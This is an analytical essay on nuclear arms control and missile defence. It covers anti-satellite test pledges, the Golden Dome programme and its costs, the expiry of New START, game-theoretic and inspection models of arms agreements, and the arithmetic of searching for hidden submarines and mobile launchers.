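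### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In February 2008 the United States shot down a failing spy satellite with a ship-based missile-defence interceptor, which showed that a weapon built to hit warheads in space can also hit satellites. India ran a similar test in 2019. When Russia destroyed an old satellite in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris.

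Vice President Kamala Harris announced in April 2022 that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. More than 30 other countries made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 states supported a United Nations resolution calling for a halt to such tests. Russia and China voted against it.

Like the informal halt of the 1980s, the pledge was simple and easy to check, because anyone with a good radar can see a cloud of debris. The United States also gave up little by making it. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and it had the most to lose from debris because it had more satellites than anyone else. It kept the interceptors and could still test them without hitting anything. It could also develop jammers, lasers and weapons based in orbit.

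### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missiles from any adversary. He called it the Iron Dome for America, and later Golden Dome. The order said that American defences should "progressively defend against a countervalue attack by nuclear adversaries", meaning an attack on cities. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit* (2025) describes this as a break with longstanding policy, since "nuclear adversaries", read plainly, includes Russia and China.

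Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. These figures cover different periods and probably very different systems. The Pentagon had not published its design and refused to brief the budget office, so the office estimated the cost of a hypothetical system that would meet the order's requirements. Guetlein complained that outside estimates took the cost of an old system and multiplied it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

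Space-based interceptors make up about 60% of the larger figure. Like the satellites planned for SDI, they would attack missiles in the boost phase, so most would be too far away to reach any given launch. They would also have to orbit at 300–500 km, where the thin air drags satellites down within about five years. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) assumes that to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, the United States would need 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, then nearly 1,600 replacements every year.

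The first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, almost as much as Guetlein's whole programme. Over 20 years the layer would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles. If an enemy could add a missile for $100 million, the defender would spend 720 times as much as the attacker. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the defender's disadvantage, because the same satellites could also engage missiles launched later or from somewhere else, and mass production might make them cheaper. But even at a tenth of the price, the defender would spend 72 times as much as the attacker, far too much to pass Nitze's cost test.

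Guetlein accepts the principle behind that test. In his April statement he called it "economically untenable" in the long run to use interceptors costing millions of dollars against cheaper weapons, and said new technology would turn the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour. He is counting partly on lasers and other directed-energy weapons, which Lamb and Grego think would take decades to develop for use against long-range missiles, if they are feasible at all.

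### A narrower aim

On 17 September 2026 Guetlein said that Golden Dome would give priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". Decapitation means a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage would link existing systems by 2028, and the second would add new technology by 2035.

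Money was a problem by then. The Pentagon wanted $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 fiscal year, but had put less than $400 million of it in the ordinary budget (Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, there's no Golden Dome, general warns* (2026)). The rest depended on a separate bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. Two days before Guetlein's speech, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that this money was unlikely to come. In November the Republicans lost control of Congress.

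But the shortage of money cannot be the only reason, because the aim was already narrower in April. That month Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, listed the attacks Golden Dome would defend against: "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks" (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026)). He did not include a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack. The Pentagon probably had no design that could stop one. The Congressional Budget Office found that even the $1.2 trillion system it analysed could not fully counter such an attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

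The narrowing appears to have resulted much more from cost and technical failure than from restraint. Giving up something a state could not build is not restraint, and no official cited stability as a reason. Work on space-based interceptors also continued. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027.

The smaller system might still be less destabilising, whatever the motive. Interceptors that protect a country's leaders help it to retaliate, much as interceptors around missile silos do, and so give an enemy less reason to strike first. This reasoning does not apply to satellites that pass over Chinese missile fields. Lamb and Grego estimate that a limited coercive strike by Russia or China could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. A defence able to stop such a strike could also stop a dozen missiles that had survived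 an American first strike. Beijing would struggle to tell the two purposes apart, just as Moscow could not be sure in 1967 that Sentinel would stay thin.

### The case against Golden Dome and its defenders

In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), the physicists Lamb and Grego argue that a defence can be both ineffective and dangerous. Much of their technical case is familiar from Nike-X, since no American system has yet been shown to reliably tell warheads from decoys in space. They add that modern solid-fuelled missiles burn for less than three minutes, which leaves very little time for a boost-phase attack.

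Like McNamara, Lamb and Grego expect rivals to respond to what a defence might become. An ambitious programme with a budget in the hundreds of billions gives Russia and China reason to assume the worst. They could add warheads, build weapons that evade interceptors, or prepare to destroy the satellites. The boost phase is also so short that the defence would have to react almost automatically, which would make mistakes in a crisis more likely. Lamb and Grego want the space-based interceptors cancelled now.

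Some critics of the programme expect, or at least recommend, a milder response. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome* advises that Russian and Chinese planners would be wise not to overreact, because no effective system is feasible soon. Soviet planners were similarly patient about SDI, but American planners in the 1960s built weapons to counter Soviet defences that never appeared. These precedents give Lamb and Grego's prediction some support but do not make it reliable. The response probably depends largely on whether large numbers of interceptors go into orbit.

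Senator Angus King asked Berkowitz in April why the country needed a shield now when deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union. Berkowitz answered that the United States faced several nuclear-armed rivals instead of one, and that stability "cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation". Russia and China had long built their own defences, and in his view they objected to American ones only to keep the United States open to coercion. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* notes that Moscow and Beijing had been expanding their nuclear and space forces for years before they complained.

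Berkowitz is right that their objections are self-interested, but so were most arguments about stability during the Cold War, and a self-interested fear can still be sincere. Russia, for example, has paid for expensive weapons to get past American defences. Russia's own defences also prove less than he suggests, because its interceptors against long-range missiles still protect mainly the Moscow area. Having several rivals is a fair reason to worry more, but it does not explain why China would be harder to deter than the Soviet Union was, or how a defence that cannot stop one large attack would help against two.

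Trachtenberg argues that restraint would achieve nothing because Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and are arming for that purpose. He can point out that China's build-up was well under way before Trump signed his order. But the build-up began long after the United States left the ABM Treaty, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an agreed limit.

### The end of New START

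New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and capped their missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. Its preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive arms, but the treaty put almost no limits on defences. Russia said when signing that it might leave if American missile defences grew too much.

Verification under New START broke down well before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. American officials judged that Russia stayed at or near those limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had no formal agreement when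 the treaty expired.

For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited American or Russian long-range missiles, or either country's defences against them. Both countries can add warheads quickly because many of their missiles carry fewer than they could hold. Lamb and Grego warn that Russia may add warheads to be certain of overwhelming an American defence.

### Weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 the secretary of the US Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first public American admission of this kind. He would not say what the weapons were, when they had been launched or whether they had been tested, according to Outlook India's *US Air Force Admits Deploying Weapons In Orbit To Deter Rivals*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought they might only jam other satellites. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and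 International Studies doubted that such a vague announcement would deter anyone, because China and Russia would need some idea of what the weapons could do and what might lead the United States to use them.

Later that autumn Reuters reported that China had tested a weapon in orbit that could strike another satellite. Asked about it, Trump replied that "we test weapons in space" too and that the United States was well ahead (Common Dreams, 2026). Such tests did not break the Outer Space Treaty, which does not cover conventional weapons, or the American pledge of 2022, which applies only to missiles fired from the Earth. As in the 1960s, the competition moved to weapons just outside the agreed limits.

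Russia and China have long proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space. Washington has rejected it because it would not cover ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which Russia and China both have, and because nobody could verify compliance. The second objection is hard to dismiss, because the United States kept at least one weapon in orbit without publicly acknowledging it, and it is unclear whether any rival had identified it. The treaty would also benefit its sponsors by stopping the space-based part of Golden Dome.

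### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on a "peace declaration". It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no limits on weapons and no date for talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

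The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers had issued the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began threatening to use nuclear weapons. A government can repeat it without giving anything up. The promised dialogue might be worth more if it takes place, because China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace" în patru puncte difuzată de China* reports that Xi called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons at the summit. The declaration's four points dealt with the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but not with missile defence or weapons in space.

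## Why agreed restraint is rare: theories and tests, 1978–2026

Rivals seldom agree to more than the Shenzhen declaration, which limited no weapons. Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count even includes terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

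Agreed restraint is surprisingly rare, given that an arms race often leaves two rivals poorer and in much the same relative position as before. They could have agreed on that position at the start and kept the money. Historians usually explain each failure to agree by its own circumstances, but since the 1970s political scientists have also looked for a general reason.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

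Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers two common pictures of an arms race. Suppose that two states each decide whether to arm. The numbers show how well one of them does in each case:

| | Both refrain | It arms alone | Its rival arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

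In the prisoner's dilemma, the state does better by arming whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, 1 instead of 0 if it arms). The rival reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1, when both could have had 3. In the stag hunt, the state prefers to refrain if its rival does, and arms only because it fears the rival will arm. With these payoffs, it should refrain if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Reassurance may therefore be enough to produce restraint in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to make cheating leave a state worse off than refraining.

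Repeating the game can sustain restraint. Suppose that the two states face the prisoner's dilemma every year, and that each will refrain until the other arms and then arm for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of a benefit of 1 received next year. Refraining brings 3 every year, while cheating brings 5 once and 1 every year afterwards. Refraining is at least as good if δ is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. But if the rival takes three years to notice the cheating, δ has to be at least 0.79, and if it takes ten years, 0.93. Governments can sustain restraint only if they care enough about the future and would discover cheating soon enough.

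Real governments seldom punish cheating so severely. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States kept negotiating new treaties with the Soviet Union while the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk was still standing. A milder response makes cheating more tempting, but it keeps one violation or false alarm from destroying everything else the two sides have agreed.

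Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when states that want only to be safe will frighten each other into arming. The answer depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the forces a state needs for defence look different from those it would need to attack:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look the same | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states need forces that threaten others | Rivals alarm each other, but can feel safe with modest forces |
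| Forces look different | Peaceful states can show what they want, but an aggressor would have good prospects | Safest |

The labels "offensive" and "defensive" can be misleading for nuclear forces, because a defence of cities may alarm a rival more than a missile that can hit only cities.

The theory explains how safe states feel better than it explains which weapons they agree to limit. In the online appendix to their article on arms control, Coe and Vaynman report searching British and American records from the interwar conferences and finding little sign that governments chose what to limit for the reasons the theory gives. Diplomats did argue about which weapons were offensive, but they tended to classify the ones their own countries relied on as defensive.

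### A model of arming and inspection

Fear of secret cheating is the most familiar explanation for the lack of agreements. Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could prove this by letting its rival inspect. They use a model to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

It has two states. B might arm, and A wants to prevent it. In each period they do the following:

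1. A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. "Conflict" here covers any costly response, including invasion, sanctions and an arms build-up by A.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, B reveals its new strength so as to demand more.
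4. If the attempt fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either puts up with this or starts a conflict. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share for as long as it detects no cheating. A deal without inspections can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- δ: the discount factor, as before;
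- λ: the chance that one secret attempt to arm succeeds;
- τ: the chance that A detects an attempt that fails;
- S: the surplus, or what the two states together gain from having a deal instead of none;
- k: the cost to B of one attempt;
- W: what B can expect in the long run once it has armed;
- V: what B can expect in the long run if the deal collapses before it has armed.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating. A can reward B with at most the whole surplus, and B loses that reward if an attempt to arm succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it.

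Suppose that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 1, k is 0.05 and W − V is 6. The temptation is then −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.49. If A has a 20% chance of detecting a failed attempt, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.252, so B would cheat and no deal is possible. If the chance is 60%, the left side is 0.576 and a deal can work. The minimum chance of detection needed for a deal is about 49%.

The condition helps explain why some limits need less checking than others. A cap of 100 nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter much less to a state that already had 100. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because they are large and look unlike anything civilian.

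### How inspections can make a deal unsafe

Suppose A's satellites and spies would detect only 20% of failed attempts, and inspectors would raise this to 60%. The inspectors would also learn things about B's forces that would help A in a conflict. Everything the two states are disputing is worth 10, measured over the whole future. Before inspections, A could expect 7 from a conflict and B 2, because the conflict itself would destroy the other 1. Suppose the inspectors' findings change these expected values to 7.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

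An inspected deal has to pass two tests. One is the same inequality as before, with the new values. B now has more to gain from arming, so its temptation rises to 0.535, still below 0.576.

The other test is that neither side would do better by openly breaking the deal. Coe and Vaynman write it as

1 + δW<sub>A</sub> − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where W<sub>A</sub> is what A can expect from a conflict after its inspectors have been inside B. (V is 2 again here, because B would close itself to monitoring before trying to arm.) In the example, the future from the next period onwards is worth 9 today. A could get 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 of that by attacking with the inspectors' information. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2) − 0.05 = 2.29. Together they could claim 9.04, so no division of the 9 would keep both of them in the deal.

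If the inspectors' information had raised A's prospects only to 7.4, the two claims would have totalled 8.95 and the deal would have survived. The deal fails once A's prospects exceed about 7.46. This example illustrates the transparency–security trade-off. When both states can arm, each has to pass these tests, and a severe trade-off for either is enough to prevent a deal.

The model also implies that if inspectors learned nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that a single secret attempt seldom succeeds, so that A has time to react. If the chance of success in the example were 30% instead of 10%, the temptation would be 1.57, and even certain detection would bring the left side only to 0.9. A weapon that a state could acquire in one step would therefore be hard to limit even with perfect inspectors.

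### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes were still running. Both governments would have been better off with a verified agreement.

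American intelligence could not have verified an agreement with Iraq from outside the country. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before 1991, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Inspectors could have found out much more, but they were dangerous to Saddam. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, describe how the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and captured recordings show them discussing the danger to the regime. Senior American officials took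 the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

This is very good evidence for why Iraq resisted inspections, but weaker evidence that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002 and they entered presidential palaces within days, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. In the model, A attacks only because B might arm. The American government, however, had been trying to overthrow Saddam for years, so proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it.

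### Cold War inspections

American officials noticed early that inspections involved a trade-off. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. A Soviet disarmament proposal raised the same problem in 1959.

Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range, had to decide how much access to give inspectors. Both sides needed inspections because satellites could easily lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see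 a breakfast-cereal factory.

The most difficult site was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. Opening every missile container would have revealed too much about the SS-25, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate. The scanner measured the second stage through the closed container and recorded little else.

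Soviet leaders also came to think that inspections were less dangerous than they had feared. When the Politburo debated inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that the Americans would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide inadequacies.

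The INF case supports the theory well because the missiles stayed the same while the method of inspection changed, but the Soviet leadership had changed too. Gorbachev wanted an agreement, and at one point his negotiators offered to let inspectors further into the factories than the Americans had asked. He may have judged the risk to be small partly because he wanted the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman also compare the freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences that the United States proposed in 1964 with the first SALT agreements of 1972. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections the freeze required, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 satellites could count silos and submarines reliably, so the SALT agreements limited launchers instead of the missiles inside them and needed no inspectors. But the Soviet Union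 was far behind in missiles in 1964 and had caught up by 1972, so it had good reason to refuse the first offer and accept the second even without better satellites.

Case studies of this kind can show that officials worried about exposing secrets and said so in private when deciding what to accept. They are much less able to show how often this worry was decisive. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Officials' stated worries can also mislead. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

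The theory is less able to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban MIRV tests. Each could have checked the other's compliance without inspectors, and Nixon and Kissinger did not want a ban.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on the technology itself. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, but they think two differences between technologies matter. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

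They apply this to 24 technologies. Some of these changed over time, which makes 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Agreements rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements cover a narrow range of activities, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Agreements almost always fail. |

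Nuclear technology shows why the second difference matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside to tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from other military activity, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspections for industrial espionage. They raised no wider military concerns, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

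Satellites became harder to restrict by agreement. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. During the 1970s they became important to ordinary military operations and to business, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify and that the necessary inspections might reveal too much.

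The administration refused because of doubts about verification and also because it suspected Moscow of trying to block SDI. The informal halt to destructive anti-satellite tests in the same decade fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice for their worst category, which is to limit what states do with a technology instead of which technologies they possess. The disadvantage of such limits is that other states may discover a violation only after it has done damage.

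They also put AI in this category. They expect the difference between a military and a civilian system to lie deep in its code, and they expect AI to have so many uses that states will be very reluctant to let rivals examine it.

Vaynman and Volpe also have a different explanation for why SALT succeeded after the 1964 freeze had failed. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, while military missiles sat in hardened silos. On this account, the missiles would have become easier to recognise even without better satellites. Vaynman helped develop both explanations, which are compatible, but we can't tell from one failure and one success how much each factor contributed.

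### Domestic politics and moments of doubt

Many scholars blame domestic politics for the shortage of agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections carried no risk, negotiators could adopt whatever level of inspection the most suspicious senator wanted. This argument works well for opponents who sincerely worry about cheating, but it does not cover those who want the weapon itself, or a legislature that refuses to fund one, as Congress did with most of Safeguard.

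In her book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in one country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, can make an agreement more likely because it leaves rivals less sure how that country will behave. To take an invented example, suppose that an agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspectors but only 5 with them, because they would discover the cheating early. The state also loses 2 from the inspections themselves, mostly through exposed secrets.

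| Chance that the rival will cheat | Average result without inspections | Average result with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 |

A state that is almost sure its rival will cheat should not sign an agreement. If events in the rival's capital lower its estimate of the chance of cheating to 50%, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with inspectors. Vaynman calls this "risking". States that had trusted each other enough to rely on informal understandings may respond to growing uncertainty by "hedging", which means writing the understanding down and exchanging a little information.

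Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as an example of risking. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' midterm losses meant for American policy. In September 1987 Reagan's officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The two governments signed the treaty that December. She also studies agreements between Egypt and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Iran and the major powers, and finds that political volatility makes agreements more likely on average.

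Her argument concerns how agreements begin. Political change can also end them, as when a new American president left the ABM Treaty.

### Arms races in the laboratory

Experimenters can change one condition at a time in a very simplified arms race, which historians cannot do with the Cold War. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019), Abbink, Dong and Huang paired volunteers for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. In any round, a player could pay A$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90% of later earnings. If they had equal numbers, the strike ruined both players, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker.

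Rockets earned nothing and striking cost money, so players who cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of their partners, should have neither bought rockets nor struck. The experimenters expected fear to change this, and compared four versions of the game. Players struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets the other player had, although they did not buy significantly fewer. Strikes were much more common when one player began with half a rocket, so that the two could never be equal. Players who earned their money by bargaining with each other, a simple form of trade, were more peaceful.

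The effect of secrecy fits the transparency–security trade-off. A player who can see they are ahead knows a strike is safe, while a player who can't see who is ahead has to consider that striking might be suicidal. But the volunteers could not agree on a limit or invite an inspector, so the experiment does not test whether monitoring can sustain restraint. They also stood to lose at most about A$40 each, which may not frighten people the way the prospect of nuclear war does.

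In another experiment, *The Costs of Conflict*, people in repeated encounters chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. They cooperated nearly a third more often when heavier arms made fighting more destructive. This modestly supports the idea that mutual vulnerability discourages war.

### Superiority and the division of the gains

Some leaders want military superiority, so an agreement that preserves equality does not appeal to them. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a believer in nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and so should prefer a deal that locks in the lead to an expensive race. But the weaker side has to sign, and Moscow would not accept four American missile-defence sites against one of its own. In the model, the stronger side could compensate the weaker one by conceding on another dispute. Real governments find it much harder to accept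 military inferiority in exchange for trade or territory, particularly in public.

The model also leaves out most of the bargaining over terms. A makes an offer that B can only accept or reject, so neither can hold out for a better share of the gains. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that disputes over terms and a lack of urgency obstruct negotiations before inspection becomes an issue. During the Cold War it took the Cuban missile crisis to convince leaders that having no agreement might be disastrous. Nothing comparable has happened since relations among the United States, Russia and China worsened, and the longer nuclear weapons go unused, the less alarming they seem.

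This kind of complacency alone can prevent a deal. If the two states in the earlier example thought an agreement would save them only 0.5 instead of 1, the left side of the inequality would be at most 0.45, even if A were certain to detect every attempt. That is less than the temptation to cheat, which would still be 0.49.

Governments that do want an agreement have a reason to hide their interest. Weisiger argues that seeming eager invites a rival to ask for political concessions in return. American officials would not want to make concessions that helped Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a treaty, while some Russian officials would rather save arms control as a bargaining chip for talks about the war. Similarly, the more American officials stress the importance of the hotline between Washington and Beijing, the more China can show its resolve by not answering.

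## Sensors that could find hidden nuclear forces, 2006–2026

Vaynman and Volpe count satellites and drones among the hardest technologies to limit by agreement. These technologies may also help a state find the missile submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear rival would use to retaliate. If the state could find all of them at once, it might be able to disarm that rival with weapons it already has.

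### How submarines and launchers hide

A missile in a fixed silo survives an attack only if the silo is strong enough or the attacker misses, while a submarine survives because the attacker does not know where to aim. Seawater blocks radar and most other radiation, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound can travel a long way underwater, but the sea distorts it and merchant ships add a lot of noise. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nuclear submarines have such difficulty detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

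A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. The crew can hide the truck in a tunnel or under netting, then move it at night or under heavy cloud.

Several kinds of sensor might weaken these protections. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, and might detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Magnetic detectors respond to a steel hull, but only at close range. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else had found it. AI could combine weak signals from all of these and search far more satellite images than human analysts can. China parades its missile launchers through Beijing, which gives programmers good pictures for training the AI to recognise them.

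### The arithmetic of a search

If a submarine travelling at 10 km/h goes undetected for 24 hours, it may be anywhere within 240 km of its last known position, an area of about 181,000 square km (π × 240²). Even on the generous assumption that one nuclear warhead could destroy a submarine 5 km away, an attacker would need about 2,300 warheads to cover that area, more than the 1,550 that New START let each side deploy.

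A mobile launcher travelling at 60 km/h that goes unseen for 30 minutes could be anywhere in an area of at most about 2,800 square km. The actual area is smaller because a heavy truck has to stay mostly on roads. A land-based missile also takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so even a perfect satellite picture taken at launch would be half an hour out of date when the warhead arrived, unless the attacker could redirect the warhead in flight.

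The area grows with the square of the delay, so small savings of time matter a great deal. The last column of this table assumes that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, and ignores gaps and overlaps between explosions:

| Time since the attacker last saw the launcher | Possible area (square km) | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,800 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 310 | 11 |
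| 6 minutes | 110 | 4 |

AI would help mainly by shortening the time between taking a picture and recognising a launcher in it, which would reduce the area the launcher could have reached. The defender can enlarge that area by moving launchers faster, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could reach in the same time.

The attacker also has to find every submarine and launcher. Suppose four submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so at least one survives 34% of the time. A surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. To reduce the chance of any submarine surviving to 1%, the attacker would need a 99.75% chance of destroying each one. If the defender also had 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying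 each of those, at least one launcher would survive about 40% of the time.

In practice the outcomes would probably not be independent, because a trick that works against the attacker's software once may work every time. In the extreme case, the attacker would find all four submarines 90% of the time and none of them 10% of the time. Complete success would then be more likely than if the outcomes were independent, but failure would be much worse.

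### Lieber and Press's calculations

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Their 2006 paper, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, claimed that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenal of Russia or China in a first strike.

A computer model of an American attack on Russia assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. It also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every target. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. It still worked if American weapons were 20% less accurate than expected, if only 70% of them functioned, or if Russian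 silos were 50% stronger.

These checks varied how well the weapons worked, but the result depended at least as much on where the Russian forces were. In the model, the United States attacked by surprise. Russian missile submarines were making about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, so all nine were usually in port. The mobile launchers rarely left their bases, and a gap in Russian radar coverage towards the Pacific meant American missiles could arrive without warning. The model thus showed that the United States might destroy forces that were not hiding. The physicist Pavel Podvig replied that Russian forces were better prepared than the article suggested, according to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University.

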